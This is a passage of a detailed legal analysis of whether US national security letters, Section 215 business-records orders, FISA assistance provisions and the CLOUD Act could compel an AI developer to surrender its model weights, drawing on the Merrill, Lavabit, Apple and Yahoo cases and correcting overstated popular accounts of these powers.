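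The FBI had asked for the dates the account opened and closed, its internet addresses, the customer's screen names and email addresses, and daytime and evening phone numbers. It also asked for billing details, websites registered to the account, and records of orders and shipping for the previous 180 days. The attachment ended with a request for anything else that Merrill considered to be an electronic communication transactional record.

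Marrero's ruling also quotes a Justice Department manual's sample attachment for requesting records. The attachment covers the date, length and method of each connection, the amount of data transferred, the internet addresses at both ends, and "non-content information" about files stored for the account. If a developer keeps its weights with a cloud company that accepts this broad reading, a letter naming the developer's account might reveal when several terabytes left the account and where they went. That would be valuable in a theft investigation, but a letter probably can't bring the FBI any closer to the weights.

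The letters would still not reach the weights file itself. The sample attachment excludes contents, and in 2002 the Deputy Attorney General told the Senate that the letters did not cover the content of messages or even their subject lines. Marrero thought it obvious that the FBI uses the letters to get information "related to a particular subscriber or account". A developer's weights record nothing about a particular user, and they usually exist before that user opens an account. The catch-all would not cover the weights either, because a weights file is not a record of a communication or a transaction. The FBI had also left it to the recipient to decide what the catch-all covered.

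### The failed attempt to widen the statute

The FBI wanted Congress to settle the dispute over transactional records in its favor. Its director, James Comey, called their absence from subsection (b) a "typo". According to The Intercept's *Senate Narrowly Rejects Controversial FBI Surveillance Expansion for Now* (2016), Senator Richard Burr told colleagues that the FBI had routinely obtained these records until one unnamed company refused to provide them.

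Soon after the mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando, Burr and Senators John McCain and John Cornyn offered an amendment to a spending bill, though Burr conceded that it would not have prevented the attack. JD Supra reported that the Senate voted 58 to 38 for it on June 22, 2016, two votes short of the 60 it needed to advance. The amendment would have let the FBI use national security letters to get internet addresses, browsing history and account information. According to Fortune (2016), it would also have covered the times of emails and the names of their senders and recipients, but not the contents of messages.

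If the amendment had passed, the FBI could probably have used a letter to obtain a chatbot company's log of when a user connected and from where. The letter would not have covered what the user typed, much less the model weights. As of April 2026, section 2709 still listed the same four items.

### Secrecy and court review

A letter can impose secrecy only if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The recipient may still tell its lawyers and the people whose help it needs to comply. A developer could therefore tell its security engineers about a letter, but not its investors or customers.

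Merrill's lawsuits helped change how judges review this secrecy. Under an earlier version of the law, a court had to accept the FBI's certification unless it found bad faith. The federal appeals court in New York struck down that rule in 2008, and Congress rewrote the law in 2015. If a recipient now notifies the government that it objects, the government has to ask a judge to uphold the secrecy. Automattic's *National Security* page says that the company, which runs WordPress.com, gives this notice for every letter it receives.

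Under 18 U.S.C. § 3511, a federal judge may also modify or set aside the demand itself if complying would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". The FBI can't enforce a letter on its own, so if the recipient refuses, the Attorney General has to ask a court to order compliance. A developer that received a letter demanding its weights could cite the statutory list and the 2008 opinion, and would very likely win.

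### How many letters, and how many to AI companies

According to ODNI, the FBI issued 8,865 national security letters in 2025, about 18 percent fewer than the 10,854 it issued in 2024. The number had been close to 11,000 in each of the two years before that. One letter can contain several requests, such as one for each of three email addresses, and the 2025 letters contained 29,203 requests in all.

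According to the Justice Department's report, the FBI made 7,519 requests about 1,962 US persons and 14,004 about 3,819 other people. The remaining 7,680 sought only subscriber details on 1,690 people. The law does not require a breakdown by nationality for these subscriber requests because the FBI usually knows little about an account's user when it makes them. The published totals combine all the letter statutes and do not name recipients, so they do not show how many letters went to AI companies.

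The companies' own figures are no more precise. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives a range of 0 to 249 for national security requests from July to December 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives a range of 0 to 99 "NSLs, orders, and directives" for all of 2024, affecting 0 to 99 accounts. Anthropic reported the same ranges for 2023.

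Congress set the options for these ranges in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. A company that combines letters with FISA orders and directives may report every six months in bands of 250, or once a year in bands of 100 after a one-year delay. To report letters and FISA demands separately, it must use bands of 500 or 1,000. OpenAI uses bands of 250 and Anthropic uses bands of 100, so OpenAI's higher upper limit does not mean it received more demands. Because of the delay, Anthropic cannot publish its range for 2025 before 2027.

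The lowest band always starts at zero, so neither report reveals whether the company received any national security demand. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers, and a court dismissed the case in 2020.

The companies can give exact figures for ordinary legal demands. OpenAI received 75 requests for users' content and 224 for other user data in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that these rose to 146 and 620 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic received 2 requests for content and 20 for other user data in the second half of 2025. All of these demands were for information about users, and OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) covers only such requests.

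A secret demand for a developer's weights would be one request affecting no user's account. It would fall within the lowest reporting band, so the published figures would not change. The transparency reports therefore show that these companies received few national security demands of any kind in those periods, but they are not evidence that the government has never demanded weights.

### When the government could demand "any tangible things"

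Business records orders came much closer to covering weights. From 2001 to March 2020, Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISC for an order to produce "any tangible things", including books, records, papers and documents. The recipient could be any person or business, not just a communication service provider, and the thing did not have to be a message or a customer's record.

The FISC used the same provision to order phone companies to produce digital call records, so a developer would have had a weak argument that a computer file is not tangible. The drive that holds a weights file is tangible on any reading.

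The FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the thing it sought was relevant to an authorized investigation. The investigation had to either seek foreign intelligence not concerning a US person or protect against international terrorism or secret foreign intelligence activity. A US developer's weights are information about a US person, so the FBI would probably have needed an investigation of terrorism or spying. It did not have to show that the developer, or anyone else, was a foreign power or an agent of one.

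Suppose that in 2019 a foreign intelligence service stole a model from a California developer, and the FBI later found a copy on a suspect's drive. The FBI could have asked for the original file to compare with the copy. A judge might have agreed that the file was relevant, although a digital fingerprint would have been enough for the comparison. An agency that wanted to run the model for its own work would have had a much weaker case, because it would have been seeking a useful tool rather than evidence for an investigation.

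An order was also limited to what a grand jury subpoena or a similar court order could obtain, and courts can set aside a subpoena that is unreasonable or oppressive. The recipient could ask the FISC to modify the order or set it aside. But the statute had no special protection for trade secrets. It required senior FBI officials to approve requests only for certain personally sensitive records, such as library, medical and tax records.

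### The law since March 2020

Section 215 lapsed on March 15, 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. The law then reverted to the text Congress enacted in 1998, except for older cases, which Section 215 still governs.

| | The 2001 text | The 1998 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive an order | Anyone | Transport companies, hotels and similar lodging, physical storage facilities, and vehicle rental companies |
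| What the FBI may obtain | Any tangible thing | Records that the business holds |
| What the FBI must show | Relevance to an authorized investigation | Specific facts giving reason to believe that the records concern a foreign power or its agent |
| When it applies | The investigation or the offense began before March 15, 2020 | All other cases |

The government might argue that a data center is a physical storage facility. The 1998 text defines such a facility as a business that provides the public, or part of it, with space to store "goods or materials", or with related services. The argument is possible for data centers that rent out floor space and racks for customers' own servers, because servers are goods, though these customers rent the space to run the machines rather than to store them. The argument is weak for a cloud company that owns the servers and rents out their use. Data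 is not naturally described as goods or materials, and the word "physical" would add little if the term covered electronic storage.

The government would gain little even if it won. An order under the 1998 text covers the business's own records, such as rental contracts, payments and visitor logs. The boxes in a rented storage unit are not the building owner's records, and neither are the files on a customer's server. The FBI must also have reason to believe that the person the records concern is a foreign power or its agent. If a lab under a foreign state's control rented racks in Virginia, the FBI could use such an order to find out when the lab's engineers visited, but it would need a search order to copy the lab's model.

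The FBI seems to make little use of the 1998 text. ODNI has not identified any orders under it in the figures for 2022 to 2025.

The 2001 text still does not apply to new cases. ODNI and the Justice Department described the reversion as current law in April 2026, and Congress has passed no lasting change to FISA since then.

### The exception for older investigations

The exception for older cases leaves a gap in the developer's protection. It depends on when the investigation or the offense began, so it can reach things created later. The FBI can keep an investigation of a foreign intelligence service open for many years. If it opened one in 2015 and the same service stole an American model in 2026, the FBI could argue that it can still demand "any tangible thing" relevant to that investigation. The power preserved by this exception is the only current records power whose wording covers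 a weights file.

The government still uses the exception, though rarely. The FISC approved three business records orders in 2025, all under the older text, compared with eight in 2024 and eleven in 2022. Court administrators reported that the judges modified all three proposed orders before approving them. Those three orders still yielded information involving an estimated 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers.

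Since 2015, an application under the older text has had to include a "specific selection term", such as a person, account, address or device, that narrows the request. Congress added this rule to stop bulk collection of records. The name of a communications company is not enough by itself, unless the company is a subject of the investigation. But the definition also allows "any other specific identifier", and two of the three applications in 2025 used a term that did not specifically identify an individual, an account or a personal device. The FBI could argue that a digital fingerprint meets the test because it identifies exactly one file. Because the rule is aimed at bulk collection, it gives a developer little protection when the government wants a single file.

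The developer would have to rely on the other limits. It could argue that the file was not relevant, or that its records of who had opened and copied the file would give the FBI as much information. It could also argue that handing over its most valuable asset was an unreasonable burden. These are good arguments, but they depend on a judge's view of the facts. The FBI would have its best case after a theft, when the developer would probably be willing to help anyway.

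Title IV of FISA lets the FISC authorize pen registers, which record dialing, routing and addressing information, such as which numbers a phone calls. By law, they cannot collect the contents of communications, which include files sent over a network. The FISC issued one pen register order in 2025, with one target, who was not a US person.

### The secret reading of Section 215

These conclusions rest on the published text, but the FISC once read Section 215 in a way that few readers of that text would have expected. In May 2006 it began ordering phone companies to give the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls, every day. The records covered the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. Almost none of the calls had anything to do with terrorism. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because some of the records would reveal terrorists'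 contacts, and analysts could find those records only by searching all of them.

The FISC accepted this argument and kept renewing the orders. It did not issue a full opinion explaining its reading until August 2013, after Edward Snowden had leaked one of the orders to the press. Senator Wyden had warned in 2011 that the government was interpreting the Patriot Act in secret, but classification rules prevented him from saying how.

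The FISC's reasoning should worry a developer more than the result does. The court treated records as relevant because the investigators' method required them, even though most of the records were not evidence of anything. A government lawyer could similarly argue that the best available model is relevant to an investigation because analysts have more seized documents than they can read and need the model to find the evidence.

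Two federal appeals courts later rejected the bulk reading. In May 2015 the court in New York held that the statute did not authorize the program, calling such an expansive idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The court in California reached the same conclusion in 2020. The FISC disagreed with the New York ruling, noted that it was not bound by it, and in June 2015 let the program continue for a short transition period.

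Congress's response therefore mattered more than the court rulings. The USA FREEDOM Act banned bulk collection under Section 215, the pen register law and the national security letter statutes. It required the FISC to appoint an outside lawyer in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless the court finds this inappropriate. It also required the government to review significant opinions for release. The bulk program ended in November 2015. The NSA suspended a narrower replacement in 2019, and its authority expired with the rest of Section 215 in 2020.

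The government would find it harder to win a ruling like the one in the phone records case under most of today's records powers. In that case, the FISC stretched the vague word "relevant", and call records already fitted the phrase "any tangible things". To obtain weights with a national security letter, the government would have to persuade a judge that they count as a customer's name, address, length of service or phone billing records. Under the 1998 text, it would have to show that a developer runs something like a hotel or a warehouse. These terms are more specific than "relevant" and so harder to stretch. Where the older text of Section 215 still applies, however, the government could again rely on "relevant".

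A developer would also have a stronger reason to resist than the phone companies did. They handed over copies of customer records, which did their businesses little harm, while a developer would be handing over the product its business depends on. When the FISC explained its reading of the law in August 2013, it noted that no company had challenged an order to produce phone records in bulk. One did in early 2014, and lost. A serious challenge from a developer would force the government to defend its reading against an opponent, as it had to when an unnamed company refused a Section 702 directive in 2022.

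The duty to review opinions for release helps only if the government carries it out, and the FISC's March 2026 opinion on Section 702 is still secret. The outside lawyer is also bound to secrecy, so the public might not learn of a new reading of the law for years.

The executive branch can also adopt secret interpretations of the law without going to a court. emptywheel's *Why Did the FBI Need the Exigent Letters OLC Memo* (2010) quotes an inspector general's report on a January 2010 opinion in which the Justice Department agreed with the FBI that, in certain circumstances, phone companies could voluntarily hand over some call records without legal process. Those circumstances are blacked out in the published report.

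An opinion of that kind can permit a company to cooperate but cannot force it to. The FBI needed the opinion because the law restricts what phone companies may do with their customers' records. That law does not restrict what a developer does with its own weights. A developer that wanted to share its model with an intelligence agency could do so under a confidential contract, without a letter or an order.

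## Whether compelled technical assistance could extend to source code, keys or weights

A developer that refuses to share its model could still receive an order to help with the surveillance of someone else. FISA requires companies to give the help that is "necessary" to watch a lawful target, even if nobody suspects the company of anything. The developer's best defense, that it is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one, does not answer such an order because the developer is not the target. If the required help could include the weights, the government could obtain them despite that defense.

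### The duty to assist and its limits

Suppose a foreign official who is a lawful target uses a US developer's chatbot. Section 702, codified in the U.S. Code as *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, lets the government demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". A government lawyer could argue that a weights file is information and that the agency can't fully understand the official's use of the model without it. The provision has no exception for trade secrets or a company's own property.

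The rules for individual orders are similar. In the U.S. Code, section 1805 (*Issuance of order*) covers Title I surveillance, and section 1824 covers physical searches.

| | Section 702 | Title I | Physical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have to help | An electronic communication service provider | A carrier, landlord, custodian or "other specified person" | A landlord, custodian or "other specified person" |
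| What they must supply | Information, facilities or assistance | Information, facilities or technical assistance | Information, facilities or assistance |
| Who orders it | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence | A FISC judge | A FISC judge |
| Special procedure for objecting | A petition to the FISC | None | None |

Only Title I uses "technical", but this makes little difference because all three provisions also list "information" without qualification. The difference in who may have to help matters more, because individual orders are not limited to Section 702 providers.

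All three provisions limit the help to what is necessary to accomplish the surveillance or search. Collection ends when the agency has the target's information, so a developer does not have to supply a tool for analyzing it, just as a phone company that helps with a wiretap does not have to supply a translator for calls in Turkish. The government could argue for a looser reading of "necessary", since in 1819 the Supreme Court read the word to mean little more than "useful" in the Constitution's grant of powers to Congress. But in FISA the word describes what it takes to accomplish the collection.

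The company must also help in a way that protects secrecy and causes "a minimum of interference" with its services to the target. The government pays for the help at the "prevailing rate". Developers rarely if ever sell copies of a leading closed model's weights, so the weights have no prevailing rate, unlike an engineer's time or rented equipment. The payment rule therefore suggests that Congress had ordinary services in mind, though it does not prove that weights are excluded.

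### How a company can object

A provider that objects to a Section 702 directive can petition the FISC. The presiding judge assigns the petition to another judge within 24 hours, and that judge has five days to decide whether it raises a serious legal argument. If it does, the judge normally has 30 days to uphold, modify or set aside the directive. If the provider refuses to comply, the Attorney General can ask the court to compel it. Either side can appeal to the FISCR and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Congressional Research Service notes that these procedures still apply to directives that remained in effect after the June 2026 repeal.

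A company that receives a Title I or physical search order is in a weaker position, because a judge has already signed the order after hearing only from the government. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) let a party ask for relief by motion. The company could also refuse to comply and defend its refusal at a closed contempt hearing. Section 1803 of the U.S. Code allows, but does not require, a judge to suspend an order during an appeal.

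A company that loses and still refuses can be held in contempt of court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, says a person in civil contempt is typically jailed until they agree to comply. Courts can also impose fines that grow each day. The Daily Beast's *Mystery Company Told NSA Spies* reports that the government threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day when the company resisted demands under the Protect America Act, the predecessor of Section 702. A leading AI developer could afford that fine, which is about $91 million a year. But the FISC's rules let the court issue "any order it deems necessary and appropriate" to compel compliance, so a judge could raise the fine.

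A company that complies is immune from lawsuits over its help. A developer's managers would therefore have strong reasons to comply, unless they thought losing control of the weights would do more damage than a long court fight.

The Daily Beast also describes a 2014 challenge in which an unnamed company refused to comply with Section 702 directives. The company argued that any surveillance on a US provider's servers requires a warrant because it will pick up Americans' messages. The government asked the FISC to compel the company to comply. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for the government, finding that the targeting and minimization rules gave Americans enough protection. She wrote that the court presumes officials follow those rules unless there is evidence of misconduct.

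A technology company that fought a federal request for information had to comply. Darrow (2017) reported in *Mystery Tech Company Fought Federal Info Request* that the released documents black out the company's name and the type of information the government wanted. Darrow quoted a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who said that even the company could not read the secret law involved.

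A developer can learn little about weights from this defeat, because the company challenged the whole program on constitutional grounds. The company that won in 2022 argued more narrowly from the words of the statute. A developer would do better to do the same and argue that its weights are not "necessary" to collect anyone's messages. The presumption that officials follow the rules would not rebut that argument, because it concerns what the statute means and how the technology works.

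### Lavabit's encryption keys

The closest known case to a demand for weights arose under criminal law and involved Lavabit, a small email service that Edward Snowden used. According to Judge Agee's opinion in *In re Under Seal* (2014), a court order of June 28, 2013 allowed the FBI to install a device to record the addressing information of one user's email, but not its contents. The order required Lavabit to provide all "information, facilities, and technical assistance" necessary for the device to work, which is almost the wording of Title I.

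Lavabit's more than 400,000 users all shared the five pairs of keys that encrypted its traffic. Without the keys, the device could not identify the target's data. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the information himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the order's 60 days. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check Levison's work.

The government then got a warrant for the keys under the Stored Communications Act, and on August 1 the judge ordered Levison to hand them over. Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison supplied usable keys and then shut the company down.

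The appeals court upheld the penalty in April 2014 without deciding whether "technical assistance" includes encryption keys. Levison had not raised that issue in the trial court, where he had objected in one sentence that handing over the keys would compromise everyone's communications. The appeals court also found that Lavabit had abandoned any argument that the trial judge made a plain error, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) case summary of *United States v. Lavabit*. Lawfare's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit* called the ruling "less than it seems" for this reason. The trial judge had said the assistance clause might or might not cover the keys, and avoided the question because there was also a warrant.

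The government could still cite the Lavabit case as one in which a court made a company surrender its own secret keys, even though this exposed hundreds of thousands of people who were not targets. The trial judge thought it reasonable to expect the FBI to collect only the target's data. A developer could answer that the FBI could not use that data without the keys, and that Lavabit had refused to deliver the data on acceptable terms. If a developer promptly hands over a target's conversations in readable form, the government has much less reason to demand anything else.

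### Apple's source code and signing key

In February 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple refused and asked the judge to cancel the order.

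A footnote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply in Support of the Government's Motion to Compel* of March 10, 2016, raised the possibility that the FBI could modify the phone's software itself if it had Apple's source code and private signature. Source code is the human-readable instructions from which the software is built, and the signature makes an iPhone accept a program as Apple's. CIO's *Government hints it may demand iOS source code, signing key* quotes the government as saying it had not demanded these because it thought this would be "less palatable to Apple".

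In the same filing, the Justice Department argued that Apple had made its own help necessary by designing the iPhone to run only software Apple had signed (emptywheel, *DOJ's Clear Threat to Go After Apple's Source Code*, 2016). An agency could try a similar argument against a developer that keeps its weights secret, since only the developer and its hosts can run the model. But Apple's design kept the FBI from reading the phone at all, whereas secret weights don't prevent a developer from copying a customer's conversations.

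The FBI dropped its demand later in March after an outside party unlocked the phone, so no court ruled on the source code. Weeks earlier, the government had told the judge that it could not search the phone without Apple. If an agency told a FISC judge that it could not do without a model's weights, the judge would therefore have reason to ask what else the agency had tried.

Companies in patent and copyright disputes sometimes inspect each other's source code under strict rules against copying, according to Reuters' *This Could Be the Government's 'Nuclear Option' in Its Fight With Apple* (2016). Apple had won permission to review some of Samsung's code. A judge who thought an agency needed to examine a model could order a similar inspection at the developer's offices.

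### Yahoo's email scanner

In 2015 the FISC ordered Yahoo to search all of its users' incoming email for a single piece of digital content. Reuters' *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016) reported that the company installed a custom program covering hundreds of millions of accounts. Intelligence officials said Yahoo had only needed to modify its existing filters for spam and child pornography. Three former employees said the program was instead attached to the core of the mail servers' operating system, where it was hard to detect. Yahoo's security staff found it and investigated until they learned that the chief executive had approved it.

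The order to Yahoo is still secret, so its legal basis is uncertain. Officials said the target was a digital "signature" linked to suspected terrorist activity. Lawyers asked how Yahoo's whole network could be a "facility" that a foreign power used. That question applies to an individual Title I order, not a Section 702 directive.

If these accounts are right, the duty to assist can include running new software on a company's systems. Yahoo ran the search itself and, as far as the reports show, did not give the government its mail system's code. An AI developer could face a similar order to scan every user's prompts for a phrase or file linked to a foreign target. Such an order would be a serious intrusion on the developer's users, but it would not give the government the weights.

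### Conflicting reports about source code

In March 2016, during the Apple dispute, press reports differed on whether the government had used FISA to demand source code. Reuters reported on March 15 that several people who had argued before the FISC or knew some of its cases had never heard of such a demand. Two days later, the technology site ZDNet quoted an unnamed person "with direct knowledge" who said the government had demanded source code under FISA and in sealed civil cases, and that the companies lost "most of the time". This person's account also appears in Techdirt's *US Government Has Apparently Demanded, And Obtained, Tech Companies' Source Code*.

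Both accounts could be true. The FISC works in secret, and usually only the people involved know about a case, so lawyers who know of some cases could easily miss a few demands for source code. Their statements suggest that such demands were not routine. ZDNet's source said from direct knowledge that the demands had been made, which would be strong evidence if someone could check it. But the published account names no company, date or section of FISA, and no second source confirmed it.

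emptywheel's *US Secretly Acting Like China Does in Public* quotes ZDNet's report that a Justice Department spokesperson acknowledged past demands for source code and private encryption keys. The Lavabit case alone could explain the mention of keys. The statement is good evidence that the department had demanded source code from someone, but it does not show that the department used FISA.

ZDNet also contacted more than a dozen large companies. Cisco said it would not give source code to "any customers, especially governments", a statement that does not clearly cover court orders. IBM denied giving code to agencies "for the purpose of accessing client data", and would not say whether it had done so for other reasons.

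The reports make a FISA demand for source code plausible but do not prove there was one. ZDNet said the government wanted the code to find security flaws it could use for surveillance. If its source was right and a court ordered a company to hand over code for that purpose, the court treated a general tool as necessary help, and a demand for weights would be less of an extension. None of the reports mentions AI models.

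### Assistance without a judge's approval

Senator Ron Wyden has warned that the government can demand technical assistance under Section 702 without asking the FISC to approve it. The statute's text supports this. A FISC judge approves the yearly certification and procedures, but the certification need not identify the places or equipment where collection will happen. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence then issue the directive themselves. A judge considers a particular demand for help only if the provider objects or the government sues to enforce it.

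This also weakens a safeguard in the court's own rules. If the government asks the FISC for something that raises a new question of law or technology, it must explain the question to the judge in writing. A request for a Title I order compelling a developer to hand over its weights would clearly require such an explanation. A Section 702 directive demanding the same thing might not, because the government does not have to submit the directive to the court before serving it. If the developer complied without objecting, the judge might never learn what the developer had handed over.

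The House version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act, H.R. 7901, would close this gap. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with three colleagues on March 12, 2026. The government would have to show that the help was necessary, narrowly tailored to the surveillance, and not an undue burden on the provider or on customers who were not targets. A provider would not have to comply until the FISC had approved the method and issued an order describing the help.

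A demand for weights would probably fail this test even if a judge read "necessary" loosely. Every customer of a model uses the same base weights, so a demand for them is hard to call narrowly tailored to one person. But the proposed rule would apply only to Section 702. A Title I order would still direct a company to give any necessary help the government requests, and the statute doesn't require the judge to list that help in advance.

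### When weights might be necessary

Suppose an official at a foreign defense ministry uses a US chatbot from abroad to summarize reports. The developer's servers receive each prompt, run the model and send back an answer. The prompts and answers are ordinary text, and the developer usually stores them with the official's account. An engineer can copy a month of these conversations into a small file, just as an email provider can copy a user's messages.

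Once the model has used its weights to write an answer, the answer can be read or copied without them. If the developer normally deletes conversations at once, it could save the official's conversations or forward them as they arrive. If it encrypts them with a key that only the user holds, the agency might demand a key, as the FBI did with Lavabit, or a change to the software, as it did with Apple. The weights would not help the agency read the conversations because they can't decrypt anything.

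An agency might instead want to reproduce the model's answers. It may have found the official's prompts on a seized laptop without the replies, or want to know what answer the official would have received about a certain weapon. It would need the same version of the model, with the same developer instructions and settings. Even with all of these and the weights, the agency could not be sure of recovering the original answers, because chatbots usually generate text partly at random.

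The developer could run the prompts on its own servers and hand over the answers, but FISA probably does not require even this. Producing the answers looks more like analysis than surveillance, because the text would not have existed before the agency asked for it and the target would never have received it.

The government would come closest to needing the base weights if its target used a customized model. Suppose the ministry has trained one on its own documents, and the agency has lawfully collected the resulting file of adjustments. The government could then compare the base weights to Lavabit's keys, because in both cases it holds data it can't use without something that belongs to the company.

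The comparison with Lavabit has some force, but the developer has a good answer because it can offer alternatives to handing over the adjustments. Only the keys could make Lavabit's data readable, and the government had rejected Levison's offer to collect the data. The developer can load the adjustments into the base model on its own servers and let the agency query the combined model there. It can also hand over the documents that the ministry uploaded for training, if it still has them, and these would probably reveal more about the ministry than the adjustments would.

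FISA's requirement that help protect secrecy applies to the acquisition, not to the agency's later analysis, so it would not support the agency if it objected that the developer's staff would see its questions. The developer already knows about the surveillance because it received the order. It could also give the agency a separate machine and keep no record of the questions.

Some kinds of training change every weight in the model, so the customized version is a complete model with no small file to separate from the rest. The government could argue that it is collecting the target's own model and that the weights are part of it. A physical search order can cover property that a foreign power "uses", so this argument does not depend on who owns the file. The developer would reply that the ministry can only send prompts to the model, not download it, and that almost everything in the file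 is the developer's work.

The agency's case would be even stronger if it needed to look inside the model. For example, the ministry might have trained the model to behave differently when a user types a secret phrase. Investigators who did not know the phrase could ask thousands of questions without finding it, and might learn more by examining the weights. A judge who accepted this argument could order an inspection on the developer's premises, with no copies leaving the building. To get its own copy, the agency would still have to explain why the inspection was not enough.

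## Why popular accounts overstate these powers, and which powers the government has used

Several published accounts say or imply that US surveillance law already lets the government take whatever an AI company holds. Most start from something true, such as the weak legal position of foreign customers, but state it too broadly.

### A wiki entry, a legal opinion and its summaries

The clearest example is Longterm Wiki's *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure*, a page on an online reference site about AI and its risks. According to a table near the top, Section 702 "applies to all AI inference, training data, and model weights on US platforms". The only source cited for this is Section 702 itself, in a footnote that describes the law as covering non-US persons' data. The longer discussion further down is more accurate, because it lists customers' queries, fine-tuning data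 and model outputs, but not weights.

The table entry is true of model weights that a foreign lab keeps in an account with a US cloud company, because the government can target the lab and order the company to hand over the file. But the word "all" makes the entry wrong, because it includes the models of US developers, whom the government may not target under Section 702. The page is right that foreign governments expose their queries to US surveillance when they use American AI services. It also has a section on constitutional and political limits, and it describes the idea that Washington "sort of" owns whatever US companies own as an overstatement of the law.

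The University of Cologne's *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage* is more careful. This legal opinion, commissioned by the German interior ministry, dates from March 2025 and became public in redacted form that December after a freedom of information request. The ministry wanted to know whether US agencies can access cloud data, including data stored in Germany. The opinion concluded that they broadly can, which was sound advice for the ministry's purposes. German ministries and companies are non-US persons abroad, and storing their data in Germany offers little protection if a US parent company can tell its German subsidiary to hand it over.

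The opinion also describes the limits of these powers. Section 702 covers only information about non-US persons outside the United States. The Stored Communications Act covers messages, stored documents and some user data, but no other business data. Executive Order 12333 imposes no duties on companies. The opinion's weakest argument is that, with some creativity, almost any information can be linked to US foreign affairs. That may be fair for a German ministry's files, which are inherently about a foreign government, but an American company's model ordinarily isn't information about a foreign power.

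Some later summaries omit these limits. *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*, from the German technology news site heise, leaves out the rule that Section 702 targets only non-US persons. This omission matters little to its German readers, but it would seriously mislead someone applying the article to a California developer. Solutions Magazine's *Even when stored in data centers in Europe, our information remains accessible* describes the laws as giving US agencies "carte blanche". Wolfenstein (2025), in *Secret BMI report reveals the illusion of digital sovereignty*, wrote that "your data belongs to the USA". But *US Access to Cloud Data*, from the German IT vendor ayedo, keeps the limit to non-US persons abroad, even though it is based on another site's summary of the opinion.

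*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a post on an AI policy forum, makes a similar claim. It says current laws "appear adequate to take control of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), though it opens with a warning that it was "somewhat rushed". The claim is arguable for emergency economic powers, but FISA gives the government no power to run a company or direct its research.

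*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey by lawyers of existing government powers over AI, lists neither FISA nor national security letters. The survey was deliberately broad, and its table of authorities includes copyright law and a statute on chemical weapons. But it was about how the government could track and license AI, so the omission is only weak evidence about whether the government could obtain weights.

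### The duty to assist and the data of foreign customers

A Section 702 directive requires a company to help collect a foreign target's communications, and it covers only what belongs to that target's account. The Longterm Wiki table overstates this power by implying that if a company can receive a directive, the government can obtain everything on the company's systems.

Loose wording in the Cologne opinion makes it easy to overstate the reach of Section 702. The opinion states that data falls under Section 702 as soon as someone stores or processes it on US territory, but the next sentence limits this to data concerning only non-US persons. A reader who quoted only the first sentence could wrongly conclude that Section 702 covers every AI model in the US.

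Another mistake is to apply a conclusion about foreign customers' data to a US company's own property. Longterm Wiki cites a Microsoft executive in France who testified under oath before the French Senate that the company could not guarantee that US authorities would never seize French data. That testimony concerned foreign customers abroad and has no bearing on Microsoft's own models, because Microsoft is a US person and its models are not in any French customer's account. The page also argues, correctly, that the companies in the PRISM program now control much of the world's AI infrastructure. But PRISM gave the NSA particular targets' messages, and nothing in the public record suggests that it gave the agency the companies' software.

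Much recent writing that mentions both AI and FISA is about how the government could use AI, not how it could obtain a model. Just Security warns that agencies could use large language models to learn more from communications they have already collected. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives the example of a model that infers someone's ties to a mosque from web visits, social media and phone location. In both cases, the government already has the model.

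### The CLOUD Act and criminal process

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 in response to Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored in Ireland. It amended the Stored Communications Act to require providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever the data is stored. The amendment did not create a new kind of order, and investigators still need a warrant or other process in a criminal case to obtain the data.

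Writers often conflate this law with Section 702. A blurb on Longterm Wiki, for example, says the two together give the government "effective legal access" to something held by the largest US builders of AI infrastructure. Menges (2026), in *Beyond The Server Location*, an article for corporate clients of the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warned that the two laws "do not create one seamless master authority", although storing data abroad offers little protection against either. Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*, a briefing for Swiss authorities, draws the same distinction.

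| | Section 702 | A criminal warrant, with the CLOUD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Foreign intelligence | Evidence of a crime |
| Whose data | Non-US persons abroad | Anyone's, including Americans' |
| What a judge approves | General procedures, once a year | Each warrant |
| What the government must show | Reasonable belief that the target is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence | Probable cause to believe that the data is evidence of a crime |

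Merging the two laws makes it seem, wrongly, that the government can demand any American's messages and files without a warrant. Section 702 requires no warrant for each target, but the government may not use it to target Americans. It does collect Americans' messages to foreign targets. The CLOUD Act applies to Americans' data, but the Stored Communications Act generally requires a warrant for the contents of messages and files, although investigators can get some customer records with less.

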